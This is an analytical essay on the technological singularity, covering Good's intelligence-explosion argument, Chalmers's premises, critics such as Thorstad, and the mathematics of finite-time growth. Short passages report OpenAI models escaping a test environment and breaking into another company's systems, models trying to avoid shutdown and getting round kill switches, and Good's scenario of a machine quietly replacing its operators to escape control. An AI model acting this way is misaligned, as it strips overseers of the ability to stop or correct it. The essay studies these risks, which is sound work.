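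Even if all of this is true, recursive self-improvement is still possible, because the loop can run through successive generations. One model helps to build a second, the second gives more help with a third, and none of them has to change while it runs. Animal species improve in a similar way, although no animal rewrites its own genes. In Chalmers's core sense of the singularity, each generation of machines creates the next. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, likewise told Al Jazeera that the singularity would most likely come "through AI rapidly designing future generations of AI". He adds that "we aren't there yet", but his reason is not that models' weights are frozen.

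The objection is still right that people start each run, but how much this matters depends on how long they take. Suppose that researchers need twelve months to prepare a new model, that each model halves the preparation time for the next, and that people always spend one month reviewing the plans before training. The generations then take 13 months, 7 months, 4 months and 2.5 months. Progress speeds up a great deal even though people start every run. But no generation can take less than a month, whereas without the review the whole infinite series would take two years. The need for chips and energy could impose a similar minimum.

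Human involvement can therefore slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. Axios reports that people still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure, and it reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for a loop that needs minimal human guidance. How much AI already speeds up research is a separate question that requires measurement.

Riemer and Peter's second objection is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask whether one has surpassed the other. This objection applies to definitions that require superhuman intelligence, but not to those based on a loop in which each generation of machines builds the next.

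### Does loss of control belong in the definition?

The question was pressing in July because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems days before Altman's podcast appeared. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of AI would be only "part of the singularity". In his view, the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh also includes loss of control in his definition, describing AI transforming civilisation "in ways we cannot control or predict".

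People can fail to predict, understand or control something, and these failures are easy to confuse here. Predicting it means saying beforehand what it will do, understanding it means explaining why it does that, and controlling it means steering or stopping it. Astronomers can predict and understand eclipses but cannot prevent them. Doctors can reliably put patients to sleep and wake them, although nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics work. A lottery operator cannot predict the winning numbers but can stop the draw.

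Altman's December interview is mainly about prediction. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he said that people in 2000 could foresee 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could still roughly make out 2025, but that he could not make a confident judgement about 2029. By this account, how far people can see ahead has shrunk from twenty years to less than three. This is an impression, not a measurement, and he surely overstates how well people in 2000 could foresee 2020. Still, he describes prediction as failing gradually, which fits a gradual singularity better than Vinge's image of an opaque wall does.

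In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never be able to predict reliably what an AGI will do, and so will never be able to control it reliably. This inference does not hold in general, since a lottery is unpredictable but still under control. Controlling something requires predicting only that it will stay within certain limits and stop when told to. Even that may be uncertain with AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the most advanced models often try to avoid shutdown in tests, and he expects more capable ones to be better at getting round a kill switch. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore stronger for systems that can resist control than for systems that are only unpredictable.

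Two cases help to decide whether control belongs in the definition. The first is a weak system that escapes. In June 2026, Al Jazeera reports, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI tools could produce a new kind of computer worm, which adapts its hacking strategy as it spreads from device to device. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, stressed that the largest language models are not the only ones that raise security concerns. If someone released such a worm, its makers might never regain control of it. Yet it could be useless at law, medicine and nearly everything else, and it need not design a better worm. Ordinary computer worms have escaped their makers since the 1980s and nobody called that a singularity, so losing control of a system is not enough to make one.

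Loss of control does not seem essential to a singularity. A government might have a superhuman system that designs a better fusion power station than any team of engineers could and finds cures for most diseases within five years, yet stops when ministers tell it to and drops any design they reject. If a singularity required loss of control, this would not count as one, however much life had changed. The requirement would also make Altman's hope for a singularity that people steer a contradiction in terms.

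Obedience might not be worth much, though, if the engineers could not follow the design. They might predict with confidence that the power station will work, because the last fifty did. They could still refuse to build it, but they would not know to refuse if it had a flaw that would appear only after thirty years. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, make a similar point in their OpenAI essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its makers have aligned it perfectly.

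The word "may" makes loss of control a possible result of building minds that people cannot understand, rather than part of the definition of the singularity. This is better because a definition that included loss of control would assume an answer to a question that people need to investigate. It would also make the date of the singularity depend on safeguards as well as on AI, so the same system could count as a singularity in a careless laboratory but not in a careful one.

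### What Altman wants to limit

The meaning of Altman's proposal depends on how the singularity is defined. If it includes loss of control, he is asking the world to stop just before it, but if loss of control is only a possible result, he is asking for a way to go through it safely. The second reading fits his views better, since he looks forward to the discoveries and told the a16z podcast that the cap need not be "a forever limit because I think people will get smarter".

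The November essay proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal, AI companies would agree on the limits together and show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

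On the podcast Altman also wanted to limit the speed of self-improvement, which is different from limiting the gap between AI and people. A system that was far ahead of people but not improving would break a limit on the gap and respect a limit on speed. A system well below the human level could improve fast enough to break the speed limit while staying within the gap limit, at least until it caught up. Altman said that he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. A limit on speed addresses that worry more directly than a limit on the gap, which is aimed at understanding.

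The limit on the gap is also harder to apply. Someone would have to measure how far ahead a system is, but its abilities are uneven, and people would be worst at judging the most important ones. The engineers with the fusion design could at least tell that they did not understand it. It would be more dangerous if they wrongly believed they understood a design, because then nobody would report that the limit had been passed.

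## Good's intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Altman's wish to limit the speed of self-improvement makes sense only if AI that improves AI could improve too fast for its makers to control. The best-known argument that it could comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on Allied codebreaking during the Second World War. The argument takes up only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Much of the paper is about the human brain, because Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

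### The argument in five steps

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
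4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Steps 3 and 4 both need more support than Good gives them, though Gizmodo calls the argument "a simple and elegant proof". A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by noting that a machine designed by people can't be better than the best machine people can design. If it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself.

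This works only if the machine outdoes its designers as a group. Good compares it with "any man", but thousands of people build an advanced AI system, using tools that others made. A machine could be better than each engineer in a laboratory and still design worse systems than the whole laboratory does. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), contains a partial answer. Good expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, while human committees have to rely on slow speech.

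Step 4 has a larger gap, because the improvements could shrink even if each machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor scores 10 per cent higher, the next 5 per cent higher, the next 2.5 per cent higher, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 122. If every step were 10 per cent, the forty-ninth successor would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

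The argument also doesn't show that each step is as quick as the last. Forty-nine steps would take about eleven months if each took a week, but 98 years if each took two years. If the first step takes a day and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, the eleventh takes almost three years.

John von Neumann recognised before Good that machines which build other machines do not necessarily build better ones. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk by lukeprog (2012), quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann describes a critical size. Automata below that size make simpler automata, but above it the process "can become explosive" if arranged properly. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

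Good had been more careful in 1962. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then, for slightly more money, of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a demanding but finite standard. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

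### A machine docile enough to control

Good attached a condition to step 5, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before this condition. The AI researcher François Chollet quotes it in full at the start of an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

Good's condition that the machine be docile limits only his claim about the last invention. A machine that was not docile could still design better machines, so the explosion could happen anyway. The condition is also odd because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. They would have to trust its advice before they had the control that would make it safe to do so.

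Good came back to the problem several times. According to lukeprog's timeline, he wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why a power switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend as its operators older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The machine in this story at first only gives advice, so a machine can be docile in the ordinary sense and still escape control.

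### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers splits Good's leap into three smaller ones. To AI+ and AI++, his names for a machine beyond the most intelligent person and for superintelligence, he adds plain AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Each of his premises holds only if nothing that he calls a defeater, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long.
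2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the argument does not need a fast explosion. Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy it in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In 2010 he did not expect human-level AI within thirty years. The mathematical results of 2026 make the premise much easier to accept than it was then.

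Premise 2 depends on people making the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving them does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain in software is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

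Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that gains in intelligence always bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system, AI₁, that is δ times as intelligent as they are, with δ greater than 1. The thesis implies that the best system AI₁ can design is at least δ times as intelligent as the best system people can design. AI₁ is no more intelligent than the best system people can design, so it can design an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself. If each system designs the next in this way, the nth is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. With a δ of 1.1, the forty-ninth system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people.

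The thesis specifies how large each step is, but not how quickly the steps follow one another. To account for speed, Chalmers adds that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware speeds up work that is limited by thinking time, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

Defeaters are whatever keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives, such as when people do not want AI+, governments forbid it, or an AI+ sees that building a successor is against its interests. Good thought of this last case in 1962 and suggested letting a selfish machine enlarge itself instead of replacing itself.

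Chalmers defines "defeater" narrowly, because the conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as one. Diminishing returns are therefore not a defeater. If intelligence stopped producing proportional gains in design ability, premise 3 would lose its support.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a choice not to pursue it. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would be an obstacle of this kind if governments and companies kept to them. When Chalmers discussed the issue at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block research that could lead to an intelligence explosion, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

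### Diminishing returns and returns on reinvestment

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

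Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

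He is probably right that good ideas in AI will become harder to find, but that does not mean progress will slow down. Chip makers kept up their pace of progress for decades by adding researchers and money. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research effort. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability requires twice as much research as the one before, and that the first takes 12 months. If every doubling lets AI do three times as much research per month, the next two take 8 months and about 5. If it lets AI do only one and a half times as much, they take 16 months and about 21, even though ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases. In models of AI research, the number r represents the balance between growing research effort and growing difficulty, and it is above 1 when progress speeds up.

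Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) centres on the same balance, which he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms, which lets it think more or better, and it then uses that gain to make further improvements. Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem, so he is more cautious than Good, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

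Yudkowsky's most direct evidence about the returns comes from human evolution, which he summarises in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Large brains have disadvantages, so natural selection enlarges them only until the added disadvantages of a slightly larger brain match the added benefits. Over the last few million years, that balance point moved towards larger brains in human ancestors. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain was becoming more useful, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving.

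The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the balance point would also have moved if better food had made a large brain's energy needs easier to meet. The benefit in question is also survival and reproduction rather than skill at designing minds. No human ancestor ever redesigned a brain, so the fossil record contains no evidence of the effects of doing so.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

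Thorstad's second main objection is that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job almost instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the job gets only ten times faster. For AI research, the slow parts might be mining, building chip factories and generating electricity. He adds that there are also physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

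In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to work with ordinary computers, such bottlenecks would limit the speed-up in progress to perhaps fiftyfold. That would still fit ten years of research into about ten weeks. Even Thorstad's tenfold limit would bring a decade of progress in a year. That might well count as "explosive" by Good's standard of 1962, because it would be far faster than any science has moved before, but it would not be growth towards infinity.

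Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in ratings.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. On the standard chess scale, a lead of 400 points means a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had noted more generally that an explosion on one scale can look like modest progress on a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale whose numbers match the ordinary meaning of "far more intelligent", but there is no agreed scale of this kind.

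Two replies to the recent philosophical critics defend weaker claims than Good's. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and much weaker against the claim that there will be a few years of very rapid progress.

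### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejects the idea that intelligence resides in a single brain. As MIRI quotes him, a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He argues that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilisation designs AI, using its books, computers and institutions, so a single clever machine could not build its own superior, just as a single clever person could not. He also thinks that civilisation has been improving itself for a very long time, and that its progress has been roughly linear.

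Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it needs so much that learning must be slow. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no record of human games and surpassed everything people knew about Go after three days of playing against itself. To the point about IQ, he replies that human brains are all nearly alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, so his life tells us little about a mind that much larger. Similarly, it would have been a mistake to conclude that people could not build a rocket from the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee never built one.

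Chollet's objection is stronger against some kinds of work than others. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules immediately determine who has won. A computer can also check a mathematical proof. But testing a new way to train AI may require an expensive training run, and testing a new chip requires a factory. In such work, the environment limits even a brilliant designer, which is the same bottleneck Thorstad describes.

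On whether one mind can outdo a civilisation, Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people coordinated online under four chess masters. Human groups evidently combine their brainpower badly. But AI researchers, unlike chess players, need equipment that depends on much of the world economy. Yudkowsky replies to Chollet's claim that progress is linear by saying that world output has grown exponentially. He largely agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames human bureaucracies.

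### Is intelligence one scale?

Good's "far surpass" and Chalmers's AI+ both require that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

The theorem is true, but almost all of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world does. MIRI's reply illustrates this with three ways to predict a series of coin tosses. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. The second, Laplace's rule, learns from earlier tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This works nearly as well as the first method when the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and far better for most other coins. The third is a person, who also notices patterns.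 If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one-third for heads, while a person soon predicts every toss.

The order of these predictors from less general to more general is clear without measuring their intelligence, but only because each one can do nearly everything the previous one can. GPT-5 does not fit into such an order with people because it gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

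Chalmers gives a better answer by dropping intelligence from the argument. He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and gains in programming ability bring at least proportional gains in the ability to create good programmers, then programming ability explodes, whether or not anything deserves to be called intelligence. The earlier objection by Riemer and Peter, that people and machines do not share one scale, does not work against this version.

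This version leaves uncertain how much else would change. An explosion in programming ability matters to most people only if it brings other abilities with it, such as doing science or keeping the peace. Chalmers calls it an open question how closely abilities are linked, but suspects that they are linked closely enough. He notes that the link can be indirect. A system that is good enough at programming might be able to write a wise system, even though programming skill does not make it wise itself.

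### Has any system shown sustained self-improvement?

El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He reports that attempts produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people devised every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. He also argues that improvement was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

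The exam scores are poor evidence of a slowdown, because gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. The rest of the record is better evidence, but it concerns systems weaker than the one Good described. He said what would happen after someone built a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, and nobody had built one by November 2025. The lack of an explosion does count against the view that the AI of 2025 was already enough to start one.

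Newer work supports part of El Louadi's claim. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed systems that rewrite their own prompts, their stored skills, their weights or the code around them. Most of these loops levelled off quickly, and without outside feedback models often made their answers worse by revising them. Nearly all the systems got better at tasks, but none in actual use had convincingly got better at improving itself, which an intelligence explosion requires.

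Zhang and colleagues connect this to von Neumann's critical size, suggesting that a system may need a sufficiently complete description of itself before its improvements can build on one another. Something like his degenerative case already occurs in model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the last and gradually loses variety. But most of the loops Zhang and colleagues reviewed involve a system working on itself. A laboratory where people use one model to help build the next can select the training data and test the result, so it may avoid problems that halt a system working alone.

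### What Good shares with Vinge, and what he leaves out

Good and Vinge agree that a mind greater than any human one would trigger a runaway, and that people could not foresee much of what came next. Good wrote that machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge considers this unpredictability part of what makes the event a singularity, but Good's argument would be just as strong if people could forecast every step.

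The argument also does not establish what would happen to society. Its conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, is compatible with universal comfort, with extinction, or with machines that do mathematics in isolation while human life goes on as before. Good had views about the social effects, but they do not follow from his five steps. In a 1965 remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". In 1962 he had predicted overpopulation, because machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because robots would do the work. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine.

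Vinge expected greater minds to appear at shorter and shorter intervals, but Good's steps include no timing, so they don't support the speed that the word "explosion" suggests.

Good's premises contain no date either, though he made forecasts separately. In 1962 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. That counts against his forecasts but not against his argument, which is only about what happens once such a machine exists.

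## When a growth curve reaches infinity at a definite date

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Good named the intelligence explosion without writing an equation for it. Later writers supplied equations, and in some of them capability becomes infinite at a calculable date. Very small changes to the equation can determine whether such a date exists.

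### Growth below, at and above the exponential

Most of these models start from a rule that links how fast an AI system improves to how capable it already is:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the general pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the speed. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. Models of AI research use r for a related number, which also has its threshold at 1.

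Suppose that A starts at 2 and k is 1 per year. One rule in the table, A log A, is not a power of A and uses the natural logarithm.

| Speed of growth, dA/dt | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 3 years | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (r = 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
| √A (r = ½) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.5 | Never |
| A (r = 1) | 5.4 | 14.8 | 40.2 | Never |
| A log A | 6.6 | 168 | 1.1 million | Never |
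| A^1.1 (r = 1.1) | 6.2 | 22 | 97 | After 9.3 years |
| A² (r = 2) | – | – | – | After half a year |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is exactly 1, the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. For r = 2 the solution is A = 1/(½ − t), with t in years, so A is 4 after 0.25 years, 10 after 0.4 years and 100 after 0.49 years. This curve is a hyperbola, so modellers call such growth hyperbolic.

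The rule A log A gives growth that is super-exponential but finite at every date. It starts more slowly than the exponential, because the logarithm of 2 is less than 1, but its percentage growth rate then rises without limit. After three years A has passed a million under this rule, while the curve with r = 1.1 has reached only 97. The A log A curve stays ahead until an immeasurably short time before the r = 1.1 curve becomes infinite.

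### A test for a finite date

The time needed for each small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at that point. Adding up these times, from the starting value A₀ to infinity, gives the date t* at which A becomes infinite. For any rule dA/dt = f(A) in which f(A) is always positive,

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, the curve has a finite-time singularity. If the total is infinite, A never gets there.

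The test is easier to follow in doublings. With r = 2, the first doubling in the example takes a quarter of a year, the next an eighth, the next a sixteenth, and all of them together take half a year. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so the total is infinite. With A log A, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, and the nth takes roughly 1/n years when n is large. The millionth takes about half a minute, but the times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so the curve is still finite at every date.

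In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) explored how little separates exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. He starts a quantity at 1 and sets k to 1. An exponent of 1.1 then gives infinity after 10 years, and an exponent of 1.01 gives it after 100 years. The date moves later as the exponent approaches 1, but it stays finite for any exponent above 1. After the first year, the curve that reaches infinity after 100 years is only half a per cent above an ordinary exponential, and no existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell the two apart.

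Kurzweil preferred a rule without a finite-time singularity. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil found A log A more plausible than any power above 1, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil derives hyperbolic growth in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* and then dismisses it for the same reason.

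A log A could arise naturally as the total research effort if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share more results. But Kurzweil's reason for choosing it is weak, because avoiding infinity does not make a curve realistic. A finite world also rules out a double exponential continued for long enough, and in the table that curve passes a million before the one with r = 1.1 passes 100.

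Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity, because the integral also depends on f(A) at all higher values of A. Suppose that A, some measure of AI capability, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. A modeller who assumes the rule kAʳ would infer that A will become infinite at a definite date. Yet if the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for a finite-time singularity.

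### Computers that speed up their own design

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early reason why the feedback might be strong enough. In his model, AI improves the computers it runs on, so faster computers make the AI work faster. Ord presents a simplified version in which computing speed first takes two years to double. The digital researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The infinite series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, by the same arithmetic as in Chalmers's example.

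The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes spending. The price of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that it would halve every two years once AI contributed as much to computer science as the whole human research community. If one year's spending, at starting prices, could buy AI equal to that community, his equations reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback soon matters more than the money.

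Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, but he thought it very likely that AI could expand the scientific community at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. He compared the effect to a single year in which people first encountered relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) links computer speed to the world's stock of knowledge. Moravec first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities become infinite at a definite date. Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker ones. If speed rises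 only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, both quantities still become infinite at a definite date.

### Why the length of each generation matters

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps a tenth of a second apart. When AI helps to build its successor, a step might last months, because someone has to design, train and test the new system before it can do any research.

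Suppose each generation takes exactly one year and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after four years to 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule becomes infinite after half a year. The stepwise version stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a week or a second.

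Infinity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter stages.
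- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generations last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second has a finite-time singularity, which it reaches after roughly a century. If both start with A at 1, then after about two years A is a 620-digit number in the first and about 3 in the second.

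The example illustrates Ord's theorem, but it also shows that little about danger follows from the theorem. Anyone living through the first process would have much more to worry about. Ord accepts the general point and warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous. Long generations with huge gains could also be worse in one respect than short ones with small gains, since society would have no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability.

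The theorem does show that shrinking doubling times need not lead to a singularity, though people often infer one from them. In the process with one-year generations, A triples in the first year and is multiplied by 7 in the second, 43 in the third and 1,807 in the fourth. Its average doubling time falls towards zero, but A stays finite at every date.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better, so the gains soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these times a great deal, but each probably has a minimum above zero.

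If each generation keeps improving AI by about the same percentage, a minimum generation time leads to the four phases that Ord considers plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
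4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens.

Solomonoff's simplified example shows the middle phases if we add a rule that no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. At the end of the fourth year, when the original series would have reached infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. The growth rate stops rising at about the date of the supposed infinity, but most of the growth comes afterwards.

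Several kinds of limit could set the ceiling in the last phase. Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a game from a hopeless position. Long before reaching those limits, AI might exhaust what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can offer. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence.

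These phases are a reasoned guess, because nobody has measured how short the generations can become. The outcome also depends on how much each generation gains. If each one added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the third phase would be a straight line.

### Infinite on one scale, 100 per cent on another

So far A has been a number without a definite meaning. This matters because whether progress is super-exponential can depend on the scale. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on a scale that records its logarithm, as with chess ratings. A double exponential likewise becomes an ordinary exponential on such a scale.

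A finite-time singularity survives this particular change of scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows past every limit also grows past every limit. It does not survive every change. Suppose that a system makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, and that its makers remove one of the 10 each month. Two people could record its progress as follows:

| Month | Average number of tasks per mistake | Tasks done correctly |
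|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | Infinite | 100% |

The values in the middle column follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the tenth month. Those in the last column rise in a straight line and stop at 100 per cent. Nothing impossible happens when the hyperbola becomes infinite, and the system may still be useless at any other kind of task.

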